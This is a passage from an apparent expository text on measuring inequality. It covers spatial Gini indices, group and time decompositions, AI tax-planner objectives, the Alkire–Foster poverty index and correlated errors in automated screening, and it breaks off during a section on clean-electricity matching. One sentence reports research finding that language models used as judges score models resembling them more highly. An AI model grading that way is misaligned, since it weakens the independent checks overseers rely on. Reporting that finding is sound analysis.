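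Another approach modifies the covariance formula for the Gini, in which G is twice the covariance between income and income rank (divided by n), divided by mean income. It replaces each person's own rank with the rank of their neighbours' average income, which gives a spatial Gini between −G and G. Dividing this by G gives a score that is 1 if the neighbours' averages put people in the same order as their own incomes, and −1 if they put them in the opposite order. The score is 0.95 on the sorted street and −0.95 on the mixed one.

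Applying these methods to regional data also requires deciding whether to count regions or people. The Mexican calculation gives every state the same weight, regardless of population, and ignores inequality within states. Weighting regions by population gives each person the same weight, but still assigns everyone in a region the same income.

Andreoli and Peluso define a person's neighbourhood as everyone within a chosen distance of them. To calculate the within-neighbourhood index, they take the average gap between a person's income and the incomes in their neighbourhood, divide it by the neighbourhood's mean income, average the result over all people and halve it. Their between-neighbourhood index is the ordinary Gini of the neighbourhood means. As the distance grows to cover the whole city, the within index approaches the citywide Gini and the between index approaches 0. The table gives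 both indices for the two streets, where a neighbourhood is a person and their next-door neighbours.

| Measure | Sorted street | Mixed street |
|---|---|---|
| Gini | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Average gap between non-neighbours ÷ average gap between neighbours | 3.17 | 0.50 |
| Spatial Gini ÷ Gini | 0.95 | −0.95 |
| Inequality within neighbourhoods | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Inequality between neighbourhoods | 0.27 | 0.08 |

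The mixed street has more inequality within neighbourhoods and less between them, so the two indices rank the streets in opposite orders. Andreoli and Peluso don't try to settle which street is better. The sorted street is better if people suffer from living beside others who are much richer, but the mixed street is better if poor people gain ambitions and opportunities from richer neighbours. An analyst who reports only one of the indices as "spatial inequality" is in effect judging one street to be better.

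An index that gives up anonymity also loses the guarantee about transfers. Andreoli and Peluso use cities of three people, two of whom live close together while the third lives far away, to show that the same transfer can raise or lower inequality among neighbours. Suppose the incomes are 2, 2 and 8. If the rich person gives 3 to one of the poor people, the incomes become 5, 2 and 5, and the citywide Gini falls from 0.33 to 0.17. If the rich person is the isolated one, the transfer makes the two neighbours' incomes unequal, and the within index rises from 0 to 0.14. If the rich person instead lives next to a poor person and gives the money to the isolated one, the within index falls from 0.20 to 0.14.

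#### Neighbourhood inequality in American cities

Andreoli and Peluso computed both indices for the 50 largest US metropolitan areas from 1980 to 2014. Inequality was high even within small neighbourhoods. In Chicago, the within index for distances under two miles rose from 0.41 in 1980 to 0.45 in 2010–14, nearly as high as the citywide Gini, which rose from 0.43 to 0.49. The between index rose in the 1980s, fell slightly in the 1990s and then stayed level.

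The statistical evidence for the rise within Chicago's neighbourhoods is weak. The census publishes incomes only in brackets for small areas called block groups, so Andreoli and Peluso had to estimate the underlying incomes, and they think the results for the smallest neighbourhoods are probably biased. They also had to place all of a block group's households at its centre, so official boundaries still affect the data, even though neighbourhoods drawn around individuals avoid the areal unit problem in principle.

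They then compared the within index, at a distance of two miles, with two outcomes for poor residents in 48 of the cities. Where the index was 0.05 higher, the effect of each childhood year spent in the city on the adult income of children from poor families was about 0.14 percentage points lower, but the life expectancy of poor men at age 40 was about 1.7 years higher. Adjusting for the cities' ethnic composition and segregation reduces the income difference to 0.10 points and the life expectancy difference to about half a year, which is no longer statistically significant.

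These correlations across a few dozen cities don't show that mixing rich and poor causes either outcome. In a later version of *So close yet so unequal*, Andreoli and Peluso (2018) tried to estimate a causal effect using the labour market's response to minimum wage rules. They concluded that lower neighbourhood inequality during childhood makes upward mobility more likely for disadvantaged children. If the life expectancy result also proved causal, a city government would have to weigh the prospects of poor children against the health of poor adults.

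### Rearranging incomes over groups

Suppose three of the six people belong to group A and three to group B. In one society, A has incomes of 1, 2 and 3, and B has 5, 6 and 7. In another, A has 1, 5 and 6, and B has 2, 3 and 7. The Gini is the same in both, although B's average income is three times A's in the first society and equal to A's in the second.

The Theil index, another common measure of inequality, makes it easy to separate out the gap between groups:

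T = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ/x̄) ln(xᵢ/x̄)

The Theil index, T, also satisfies anonymity, and it is 0.160 in both societies. But it splits exactly into a within-group part and a between-group part. The between-group part is what T would be if everyone received their own group's mean income. In the divided society, one half of the people have a mean income of 0.5 times the overall mean and the other half have 1.5 times, so this part is ½ × 0.5 × ln 0.5 + ½ × 1.5 × ln 1.5 = 0.131, or 82% of the total. In the other society, both groups have a mean of 4, so the between-group part is 0.

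The development economist Frances Stewart calls inequality between culturally defined groups, such as ethnic or religious ones, horizontal inequality. She contrasts it with vertical inequality, which is inequality among individuals or households regardless of group. Her work connects horizontal inequality with the risk of violent conflict, and applies the concept to political power, access to services and cultural recognition as well as income. A government that monitored only the Gini coefficient could miss a widening gap between two groups if the overall distribution of incomes stayed similar.

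This repair requires someone to decide which groups count. Dividing the six people by religion or region may give a very different between-group figure from dividing them by ethnicity. Splitting a group into smaller ones never lowers the between-group part of the Theil index, and if every person is a group of one, it equals T. Weighting groups by size is also a choice, and it means that a small minority can be very poor without adding much to the index, even if its treatment is the main injustice in the country. The between-group part also depends only on group means, so it would still be 0 if group A's incomes changed from 1, 5 and 6 to 4, 4 and 4.

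A decision rule that ignores group membership does not ensure that groups do equally well. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) models an automated lender whose decisions affect the later wealth of two groups. Under three rules that ignored group, the richer group's wealth ended up growing roughly nine to ten times as fast as the poorer group's. As the gap widened, the poorer group applied for fewer loans and received a shrinking share of them. A policy trained by reinforcement learning, with equality of outcome as its fairness criterion, kept the two growth rates nearly equal and still earned more than all but one of the other rules. The simulation is artificial, but it shows that even if a lender may have good reasons to ignore group when making decisions, a regulator who also ignores it when judging the results will miss the gap.

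### Rearranging incomes over time

The next year, the six people again have incomes of 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7. Either everyone has kept the same income, or the order has reversed, so that the person who had 1 now has 7, the person who had 2 now has 6, and so on. The Gini for each year is 0.306 in both cases, but the reversal reduces the Gini of their total income over the two years to 0, because everyone has earned 8.

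Economists often use a growth incidence curve to describe who gained from growth. It plots the percentage change in income at each rank between one year and a later one. This curve is anonymous, because the tenth-poorest person may be someone different in each year. A non-anonymous curve ranks people by their initial income and follows the same individuals.

| Income in year 1 | Change at the same rank | Change for the same person, if the order reverses |
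|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | +600% |
| 2 | 0% | +200% |
| 3 | 0% | +67% |
| 5 | 0% | −40% |
| 6 | 0% | −67% |
| 7 | 0% | −86% |

In 2006, Stephen Jenkins and Philippe Van Kerm connected the two views by writing the change in the Gini as reranking minus progressivity. Both terms use a figure computed by putting people's new incomes and old ranks into the Gini's covariance formula. Progressivity is the old Gini minus this figure, and reranking is the new Gini minus this figure. In the reversal, the figure is −0.306, so progressivity is 0.306 + 0.306 = 0.61. Reranking is also 0.61, so the two cancel and the Gini does not change.

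Jenkins and Van Kerm used this to explain how inequality in the United States rose substantially in the 1980s even though income growth favoured people who had started out poor. Enough people changed places for reranking to outweigh progressivity. Commentators who said that the poor had fallen behind were comparing whoever was poor at the start with whoever was poor at the end.

Non-anonymous curves have a well-known bias. Some people have a low income in the first year because of a temporary setback or a reporting error, and most of them appear to gain income afterwards. The curve can therefore slope in favour of the poor even when nobody's long-term prospects have changed. Averaging each person's income over several years reduces this problem but requires data that follow the same people for longer.

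The choice of curve also depends on whether one thinks a person's starting point gives them a special claim on later gains. For those who think it does, François Bourguignon has developed ways of ranking growth episodes based on both initial and final incomes. Someone who cares about the people who were poor in the first year would consider the reversal excellent, while someone who cares about how many people are poor at any one time would see no improvement, since there is just as much poverty in the second year.

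### A tax planner trained on equality times productivity

The indices so far describe an economy after the fact. Researchers at Salesforce made one of them part of a training objective in *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020). They trained a simulated government to set income taxes using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The simulated taxpayers learned at the same time, each trying to earn money without working too much. The AI Economist is now mainly of historical interest, but its objective is simple enough to examine completely, and researchers have kept using closely related ones.

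The fullest account is the revised version, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021). It describes a grid world in which four or ten agents collect wood and stone, trade them for coins and build houses. The most skilled builder can earn three times as much per house as the least skilled. Each run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, using the same rates for every agent, and at the end it divides the revenue equally among them.

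For one set of experiments, the planner's objective was equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins the agents hold, and equality is

1 − (N/(N − 1)) × G

where N is the number of agents and G is the Gini of their coins. The factor N/(N − 1) makes equality exactly 0 when one agent holds everything. Multiplying this out gives a simpler form of the objective, which is total coins minus the sum of the gaps between all pairs of agents divided by N − 1. If the six people from the earlier example were the agents and their incomes were coins, the score would be 24 − 44/5 = 15.2.

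Because each person's gaps depend on their rank, the objective is also a weighted sum of holdings. The weights fall in equal steps from 2 for the poorest agent's coins to 0 for the richest agent's. An extra coin for the richest agent has no direct effect on the objective, because the gain in productivity and the loss in equality cancel exactly. It can still help indirectly, for instance if the agent pays tax on it. This weighting is a strong value judgement, although the formula looks like a neutral compromise between two goals.

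By its own measure, the planner's taxes scored higher than those from a leading formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The gain was over 12% with four agents in a world of four connected areas, and 8.6% with ten agents. In a one-step economy where the Saez formula is known to be optimal, a planner trained on a utilitarian objective found nearly the same tax rates. The planner also coped with agents who learned to shift income between years to pay less tax. The 2020 version reported a 16% gain over Saez, and in its trials with human players the learned tax policy achieved a similar balance of equality and productivity to the Saez tax.

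The ranking of the other tax systems depended on the objective. The Saez tax always beat a version of the US federal schedule under a utilitarian objective, which averages the agents' utilities with more weight on those with low incomes. Under equality times productivity, the federal schedule often did better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the AI Economist's own advantage also depends on the choice of welfare function.

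#### What the objective ignored

In some of the simulated worlds, impassable water separated an upper half with wood and stone from a lower half with only stone. The researchers varied which agents started in the upper half, and this changed how much everyone earned and which taxes worked best. But the objective depends only on the list of final holdings. If these are 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7, the score is 15.2 whether the three richest agents all live in the upper half or the rich and poor are spread across both. Closing a large gap between the two halves would not raise the planner's score if the list of holdings stayed the same.

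Giving the planner more information would not have fixed this. The 2020 version could observe the agents' positions, but Zheng and colleagues left the map out of the planner's observations in 2021 after pilot experiments suggested it made no difference to performance. Positions could only help the planner predict how agents would respond to taxes, because the reward did not depend on where the coins ended up. Every agent also faced the same tax schedule, so even a planner with a different objective would have had few ways to help one half in particular.

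The objective accounted better for income over time because it used accumulated coins, so an agent with one bad year and one good year could end up level with an agent who had two average years. But its score would stay the same if two agents with different histories exchanged their holdings at every step. The utilitarian objective was sensitive to one more kind of rearrangement, since an agent's utility fell with the amount of work done. Giving the most coins to the agents who had worked least could therefore change its score, but moving rich agents from one half of the map to the other would still have no effect.

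#### Later tax planners

Several successors replaced the trained planner with a language model. In *TaxAgent* (2025), Wang, Fang and colleagues had a language model set taxes for 50 simulated households over 120 months, and again judged the results by equality times productivity. The language model ended with a higher score than the Saez tax, the US federal schedule and an economy with no taxes. In *LLM Economist* (2025), Karten, Li and colleagues gave each of up to 100 simulated workers an age, a gender and an occupation, based on US census data. These details affect the workers' behavior, but the welfare function only divides each worker's utility by their pre-tax income and sums the results. A society in which women held all the low incomes would therefore score the same as one in which they held half of them, provided the incomes and utilities were the same.

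*Economic World Model* (2026) reports that a language model guided by an economic simulator raised aggregate welfare by 34.4% in the final year, while total output fell by 11.1%. The trade-off is visible because the researchers reported output separately, but an aggregate welfare figure doesn't show which regions or groups gained.

*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) does include groups. It simulates several governments that compete for capital, each with its own households. Each government maximises the logarithm of its output times 1 minus the Gini among its own households. With two groups, the paper's training method produced an average income Gini of 26.3%, compared with 27.7% for a standard method, and 4.1% more output. With five groups, it produced the lowest inequality of the four methods tested but also the lowest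 output.

These Ginis measure inequality within each group, and no government's objective includes the gap between groups. In the divided society, where A has 1, 2 and 3 and B has 5, 6 and 7, the Ginis within the groups are 0.22 and 0.07. In the society where both groups have the same mean income, both are 0.28. Both governments therefore do better on the equality half of this objective when one group holds all the low incomes.

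## Averages that ignore whether failures fall on the same people

Poverty usually involves several deprivations at once, and governments often publish a separate rate for each. Suppose 20% of a country's people lack schooling, 20% lack clean water and 20% lack health care. If these are the same people, 20% of the population lacks at least one of the three. If nobody lacks more than one, 60% does. If the three deprivations are independent, the share is 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%. The published rates are marginal distributions and are the same in all three cases, so nobody can tell from them which case holds. Larger surveys of each service would not help unless they covered all three for the same people.

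### When concentration counts as a loss

Suppose Dina has clean water but no health care, while Emil has health care but no clean water. If Emil's health care goes to Dina, she has both and he has neither. Economists call this kind of rearrangement, which leaves one person with at least as much of everything as the other, a correlation-increasing switch. Much of their work on it goes back to Atkinson and Bourguignon's *The Comparison of Multi-Dimensioned Distributions of Economic Status* (1982).

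Whether the switch is a loss depends on how the two goods combine. Let u(water, care) be the value of one person's situation, with 1 for having a good and 0 for lacking it, and let social welfare be the sum of these values. The switch then changes welfare by

u(1,1) + u(0,0) − u(1,0) − u(0,1).

Suppose one person has clean water and another has health care, and a switch gives both goods to one of them and neither to the other. The switch lowers the total value if health care adds less to the life of someone who already has clean water. (For quantities that vary continuously, the condition is that the cross-derivative of u, the value a person gets from the two goods, is negative.) If each good is worth 7 alone and the two together are worth 10, the total falls from 14 to 10. But medicine for diarrhoea may do little for someone who still drinks dirty water. If each good is worth 3 alone and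 the two together are still worth 10, the switch raises the total from 6 to 10. If the values add up, the switch doesn't change the total, and the separate rates of access to each good are all one needs to know.

The function u can also give extra weight to people who have little. Taking square roots of the values in the second case turns the gain into a loss, from 2√3 = 3.46 to √10 = 3.16. So two people can agree that water and medicine work best together and still disagree about the switch.

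### The Alkire–Foster measure

The most widely used index that looks at combinations comes from Alkire and Foster (2009), in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*. It uses two kinds of cutoff. The first decides whether a person is deprived in each dimension, for instance by having less than six years of schooling. Each dimension has a weight, the weights sum to 1, and a person's deprivation score c is the sum of the weights of everything they lack. The second cutoff, k, is the score at which a person counts as poor. The index is

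M₀ = H × A

where H is the share of people who are poor and A is the average score among the poor. Equivalently, M₀ is the average of all scores after setting those of non-poor people to zero.

The obvious defect of H alone is that it stays the same when a poor person becomes deprived in another way. M₀ rises in that case because A rises. M₀ also works with yes-or-no data, which is most of what household surveys provide on things like sanitation.

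The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and an Oxford research centre publish a global version with ten indicators. Health, education and living standards each get a third of the weight, and people count as poor if their score is at least a third. According to UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026), 1.2 billion (18.9%) of the 6.3 billion people in 108 countries are poor by this standard. For comparison, the World Bank (2026) estimates that 10.4% of the whole world's population lived in extreme monetary poverty in 2024.

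The number of poor people rose by 51.5 million on a like-for-like basis, the first increase since the index began in 2010, but living conditions did not necessarily get worse for that many people. UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) attributes 15.8 million of the increase to new population estimates for 95 countries that had no new survey. The rest reflects a combination of changes in poverty rates, demographic shifts and differences in which indicators the surveys covered.

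#### What the measure fixes, and what it leaves

In this example, ten people need four equally weighted services: schooling, water, health care and electricity. Two people lack each service, so the deprivation rate for each is 20%. A person counts as poor if they lack at least two services. The table shows five ways to distribute the eight deprivations. Its last column gives a proposed correction, the average of the squared scores.

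| Who lacks what | Lack at least one | H | A | M₀ | Squared count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight people lack one service each | 80% | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |
| Four people lack two each | 40% | 40% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Three people lack 3, 3 and 2 | 30% | 30% | 67% | 0.20 | 0.1375 |
| Three people lack 4, 2 and 2 | 30% | 30% | 67% | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Two people lack all four | 20% | 20% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

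M₀ distinguishes the first layout from the others, which the four separate rates cannot do, but it is 0.20 for all the others. *Multidimensional Poverty Measurement and Analysis*, by Alkire, Foster and colleagues, recommends publishing H and A alongside M₀. Doing so distinguishes most of the remaining layouts, but the one with 3, 3 and 2 and the one with 4, 2 and 2 still have the same H and A.

M₀ is sensitive to how deprivations are combined only because it sets the scores of people below the cutoff k to zero. If every deprivation in the population belongs to someone who is poor, this step changes nothing, and M₀ is the average of the four separate rates. If k were so low that a single deprivation made a person poor, rearranging the same deprivations among people would therefore never change M₀.

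The cutoff can even make M₀ move the wrong way, falling when the same deprivations become more concentrated. Suppose Dina lacks schooling and water, and Emil lacks schooling and health care. Both are poor. If Dina loses her health care to Emil, she lacks three services and he lacks one. Emil is no longer poor, so M₀ leaves out his remaining deprivation and counts three deprivations for the pair instead of four.

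The cutoff is still useful in real data, where raising it can reveal a wider gap between groups. Alkire and Foster applied the measure to a 2004 survey of 45,884 American adults, using income, health, health insurance and schooling. With k set at one deprivation, M₀ is the average of the four separate rates, and it was 0.303 for Hispanic adults and 0.102 for white adults, a ratio of 3. With k set at two, M₀ was 0.229 and 0.050, a ratio of 4.6. With k set at four, which counts only people deprived in all four, the ratio was about 10.

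Among Hispanic adults, 75% of all deprivations fell on people with at least two, compared with 49% among white adults (the second pair of figures divided by the first). Some overlap is inevitable when rates are high. But if the four deprivations were independent and equally common, the shares would have been about 66% and 28%, so deprivations overlapped more than chance predicts in both groups.

Household surveys limit what any of these indices can measure. The global index counts everyone in a household as deprived in nutrition if any member with nutritional data is undernourished, and in school attendance if any school-aged child is out of school. A household in which one child is both undernourished and out of school therefore has the same score as a household in which one child is undernourished and another is out of school.

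#### Why the correction costs a breakdown

The squared count gives a person's fourth deprivation more weight than their second. *The Role of Inequality in Poverty Measurement* (Alkire and Foster, 2019) defines a family of measures that raise each poor person's score to a power γ and average the results over the population. A power of 0 gives H, 1 gives M₀ and 2 gives the squared count. *Distribution-Sensitive Multidimensional Poverty Measures* (Datt, 2019) also argues for measures that rise when a given set of deprivations becomes more concentrated among the poor.

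Ministries like M₀ because it can be broken down by service. It is the weighted sum, across services, of the share of people who are poor and lack that service. A government can say that schooling accounts for 30% of poverty and see the figure fall when it builds schools.

Alkire and Foster (2016), in *Dimensional and Distributional Contributions to Multidimensional Poverty*, proved that no index can have both this breakdown and the sensitivity to concentration that M₀ lacks. This is because a breakdown makes the index a sum of terms, each of which depends on a single service once the poor have been identified. When one poor person takes over a deprivation from another and both stay poor, the number of poor people who lack each service stays the same. Anonymity prevents a term from depending on which poor people lack the service, so neither the terms nor their sum changes.

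One can still divide the squared count into a contribution from each service, but the contributions mean something different. Datt suggested using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Using the global index's weights, Alkire and Foster found that this method gave counterintuitive results for most measures in their family, with the exception of the squared count. For the squared count, a service's contribution is its contribution to M₀ multiplied by the average score of the poor people who lack it.

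Even this well-behaved version has a drawback, because a service's contribution can change while the same people lack that service. In the table's fourth layout, Farah lacks all four services, Goran lacks schooling and water, and Hana lacks health care and electricity. Each service contributes 0.0375 to the squared count. If Farah gets electricity and Goran loses it, the result is the third layout. The contribution of health care falls from 0.0375 to 0.031, so a health minister would be credited for a change in the electricity supply, although Farah and Hana are still the only people who lack health care.

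Alkire and Foster therefore advised keeping M₀ as the main index and publishing a measure of inequality beside it. UNDP does this in its *Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2025), where the row for Vanuatu gives an H of 27.8%, an A of 42.1%, an index value of 0.117 and a figure of 0.009 for inequality among the poor, which is the variance of their scores. The squared count equals H × (A² + variance), so for Vanuatu it is 0.278 × (0.177 + 0.009) = 0.052. A separate column addresses this particular omission without changing the index or its breakdown, but it works only if people read it, since the headline and the rankings still use M₀ or H.

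### Wrong rejections that coincide

The same arithmetic applies to decisions about people. Suppose three employers use automated screening, and each system wrongly rejects 10% of the 10,000 qualified people who apply to all three. Each employer can audit its own system and will find a false rejection rate of 10%, whatever the other two do.

| Wrong rejections per person | Errors independent | Errors coincide |
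|---|---|---|
| None | 7,290 | 9,000 |
| One | 2,430 | 0 |
| Two | 270 | 0 |
| Three | 10 | 1,000 |

Both columns have 3,000 wrong rejections. The share of applicants who receive only rejections is 0.1% when errors are independent and 10% when they coincide. Coinciding errors also leave more people unaffected, as concentrated deprivation does.

Errors coincide if all three employers buy the same product. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of planting fields with a single crop. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan's 2021 paper *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* shows that it can be bad even for the employers. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest remaining candidate on its ranking. A firm can use its own evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's,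 or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, an algorithm can be more accurate than the evaluators and improve each firm's expected hire whatever the other firm does, yet lead to worse hires overall when both firms use it than when both use their own evaluators.

A small case shows how. Three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1 to either firm. For a human evaluator, each pair in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely, so the best candidate comes first 57.1% of the time. For the algorithm the factor is 0.46 instead of 0.5, which raises that to 59.8%. The average value of a firm's hire is then:

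| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 2.241 | 2.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 2.277 | 2.236 |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it and end up with 2.236 each instead of 2.241. The loss comes from the firm that chooses second. A ranking of its own would give it some chance of spotting a good candidate whom the first firm overlooked, but with a shared ranking it overlooks the same candidate.

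The loss here is tiny, and it disappears once the algorithm puts the best candidate first more than about 60.5% of the time. The result proves that better accuracy for each firm does not guarantee better hiring overall, but it gives little indication of how often better accuracy fails to improve hiring. It also concerns only the quality of the people hired, so it holds whether or not one cares how rejections are distributed among applicants.

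### How often systems fail the same people

In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and colleagues proposed dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems' errors were independent. They call a high ratio outcome homogenisation. In the example with three employers, the ratio is 1 if the errors are independent and 10% ÷ 0.1% = 100 if they coincide.

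Like Moran's I, this ratio has a range that varies from case to case. For three systems with equal error rates e, its maximum is 1/e², which is 10,000 when e is 1%, 100 when it is 10% and about 11 when it is 30%. A ratio of 10 therefore means that failures coincide almost completely if the error rate is 30%, but not if it is 1%, so comparisons between systems of different accuracy need care.

Bommasani and colleagues used the measure to test whether shared components lead to shared failures. On data sets used to study fairness, they compared models trained on the same data with models trained on separate data. Sharing the data reliably raised the ratio, and the effect was generally larger for individuals than for demographic groups, so an audit by group would have missed part of it. They also tested models built on a common foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt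 to many tasks. Those results were mixed and depended on how they had adapted the foundation model.

Those models were trained for the experiment. Connor Toups, Bommasani and colleagues studied commercial products in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023). They used records of how competing services had classified the same text, images and speech in 11 data sets, and counted the inputs that every service got wrong. Such failures were consistently more common than they would be if the services' errors were independent. The records also covered several years, and when a service improved, the people who benefited were mostly those whom a competitor had already classified correctly. A falling average error rate was therefore little evidence of improvement for the people whom every service failed.

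The same study examined the diagnosis of skin conditions from photographs. Both the models and dermatologists had racial disparities in accuracy, but only the models had a further racial disparity in their joint failures.

Competition between developers may not provide much variety in the errors language models make. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues tested more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected if they had picked at random among three wrong answers. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture were more alike, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed.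 Shashwat Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), using a measure of similarity that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They also found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. An employer that uses one language model to check another's rejections may therefore get a less independent check than it expects.

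The models in both studies are much weaker than today's, and multiple-choice questions are only a rough guide to how models make decisions about people. But if the trend with accuracy has continued, variety among suppliers gives less protection now than it did then.

#### Shared systems or hard cases

Systems can fail on the same people even if they share no components. Suppose three separately built systems screen job applicants, and a tenth of the qualified applicants have unusual CVs. Each system wrongly rejects 64% of that group and 4% of the other qualified applicants, so its average error rate is still 0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 4% = 10%. Even if the systems make their errors independently within each group, all three reject 0.1 × 0.64³ + 0.9 × 0.04³ = 2.6% of qualified applicants. That is 26 times the 0.1% they would all reject if their errors were completely independent.

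Replacing one of the three suppliers would not reduce the 2.6%, because the systems have different code but the same difficulty with unusual CVs. Shared difficulty may also explain part of the pattern among language models, since the questions that accurate models still get wrong are likely to be hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. The experiment with shared training data is better evidence that sharing itself is a cause, because the researchers changed the sharing and kept the task the same.

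### Is concentrated failure worse?

Prioritarianism, a view in ethics associated with Derek Parfit, gives one reason to think so. It holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Suppose each wrong rejection reduces a person's well-being by the same amount. Three rejections then do the same total harm whether they fall on three people or one. But someone who has already had two is worse off when the third arrives, so a prioritarian gives the third more weight. The squared count likewise gives each further deprivation a person suffers more weight than the one before.

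The argument is weaker than it looks, because prioritarians give priority to people who are badly off overall. If the person with three rejections is rich and well connected, and the alternative is one rejection each for three people who can't pay their rent, a prioritarian may well prefer the concentrated pattern. To compare the patterns, a prioritarian needs to know what else is going wrong in the lives of the people rejected, as well as how many rejections each person gets. A utilitarian cares only about total well-being, and so is indifferent between the patterns if total well-being is the same in both.

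According to the argument from second chances, the total harm differs between the two cases. Most applicants need only one job, so a first rejection delays them, but a rejection from the last employer leaves them without a livelihood. If the serious harm is getting no offer at all, 10 people suffer it when errors are independent and 1,000 when errors coincide. A utilitarian can accept this argument, because its only claim is that the average error rate is a bad measure of harm. In Atkinson and Bourguignon's terms, job offers are close substitutes, so concentrating them on the same people is a loss.

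Errors that fall on the same people can be better when one failure is enough to reject someone. A mortgage applicant, for example, may have to pass an identity check, a credit check and an insurer's check. If each check wrongly rejects 10% of qualified borrowers, 27.1% of them are turned away when the errors are independent, but only 10% when the errors all fall on the same people.

Hiring is more complicated because the number of jobs may be fixed. If three employers have three vacancies, three people will be hired whatever the systems do, and a second chance for one applicant takes a place from another. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg's *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2024) models a large market of this kind. When employers share an algorithm, they hire less suitable people under plausible assumptions about the errors, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model. But more applicants get their first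 choice, because those the algorithm ranks highly get offers from every employer and can choose among them. The figure of 1,000 against 10 therefore fits licences, bank accounts or benefits better than a job market with few vacancies.

#### If the shared system is more accurate

Defenders of a shared system can reply that pooling data and money makes it more accurate, so it makes fewer errors in total than separate systems would. How much more accurate it has to be to cause less harm depends on which harm one counts. The table compares a shared system with three independent systems that each wrongly reject 10%.

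| Harm | Three independent systems | Error rate at which a shared system does equally well |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrong rejections | 10% | 10% |
| At least one wrong rejection | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| Average squared share of rejections | 0.04 | 4% |
| Rejection by all three | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A shared system with an error rate of 5% halves the number of wrong rejections. It is far better for the mortgage applicant, slightly worse by the squared count, and 50 times worse for people who need only one acceptance. The last comparison overstates the disadvantage of sharing because it assumes that separate systems fail independently, and real systems never fully do. In the example with unusual CVs, three separate systems all reject the same 2.6% of applicants, so a shared system with an error rate of 2% would be better by every measure in the table. Accuracy is a good defence of a shared system if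 the gain is large and the alternatives would have failed the same people anyway, but a poor one if the gain is a percentage point or two and the alternatives make different mistakes.

### Diversifying and randomising decisions

The obvious fix is for employers to use different systems. Bommasani and colleagues' experiment suggests that training the systems on separate data would help, but each system would then have less data and might be less accurate. Buying from different developers is easier, but the evidence from language models suggests it is less effective. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, each firm does better by adopting the shared algorithm, so variety that benefits everyone may not last unless a regulator or a large buyer insists on it.

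Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary rule at one firm need not wrong anyone, but that the same rule across a whole sector can shut a person out of many opportunities for no good reason. They proposed adding randomness to decisions so that the same people are less likely to be rejected everywhere. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024), by Shomik Jain, Creel and Ashia Wilson, makes a broader case for randomising. It argues that people with uncertain claims to a scarce good should each have some chance of getting it, and that a fixed ranking gives those just below the cutoff none.

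The case for a lottery is strongest when the system cannot tell applicants apart. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 qualified applicants pass easily and the other 2,000 have the same borderline score, and each of three licensing offices can accept half of those 2,000. If all three offices break ties with the same rule, they all reject the same 1,000 people. If each office holds its own lottery, 2,000 × (½)³ = 250 people are rejected by all three on average. The expected number of wrong rejections is 3,000 either way, so the lottery does not reduce accuracy. The draws have to be separate, because if the supplier draws once and sends the result to all three offices, all three again reject the same 1,000 people.

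Randomising further from the borderline lets more unqualified people through. If each office ignored a fifth of the system's rejections at random, the share of qualified people rejected everywhere would fall from 10% to 10% × 0.8³ = 5.1%. But an unqualified person whom the system had correctly rejected would now have a 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8% chance of getting at least one licence. That chance is plainly too high for dangerous drivers, though it might be acceptable for a small business grant.

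A lottery also does little for applicants with unusual CVs if the systems confidently score them low, because they never reach the borderline. They need a system that can read their CVs, or a person to read them. Finding these applicants requires linking the decisions that different organisations made about the same person, which a regulator can't do if it collects only each organisation's error rate.

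## Yearly clean-electricity totals and the hour of generation

Yearly totals of clean electricity don't show whether the clean power was available in the hours when the buyer used electricity, just as an audit of each employer's error rate doesn't show whether the errors fall on the same applicants.

Clean generators receive a certificate for each megawatt-hour (MWh) they produce, and they can sell it separately from the electricity. A company that uses 200,000 MWh in a year and holds certificates for 200,000 MWh can call its electricity 100% renewable and report zero emissions from it. The rules come from the Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol, which publishes some of the most widely used standards for corporate emissions. As GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) explains, its 2015 guidance requires a location-based figure, which uses the average emissions of the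 local grid, and usually also a market-based figure, which uses the company's contracts and certificates. Yearly matching is a way to bring the market-based figure to zero. The condition is

Σₜ gₜ ≥ Σₜ dₜ

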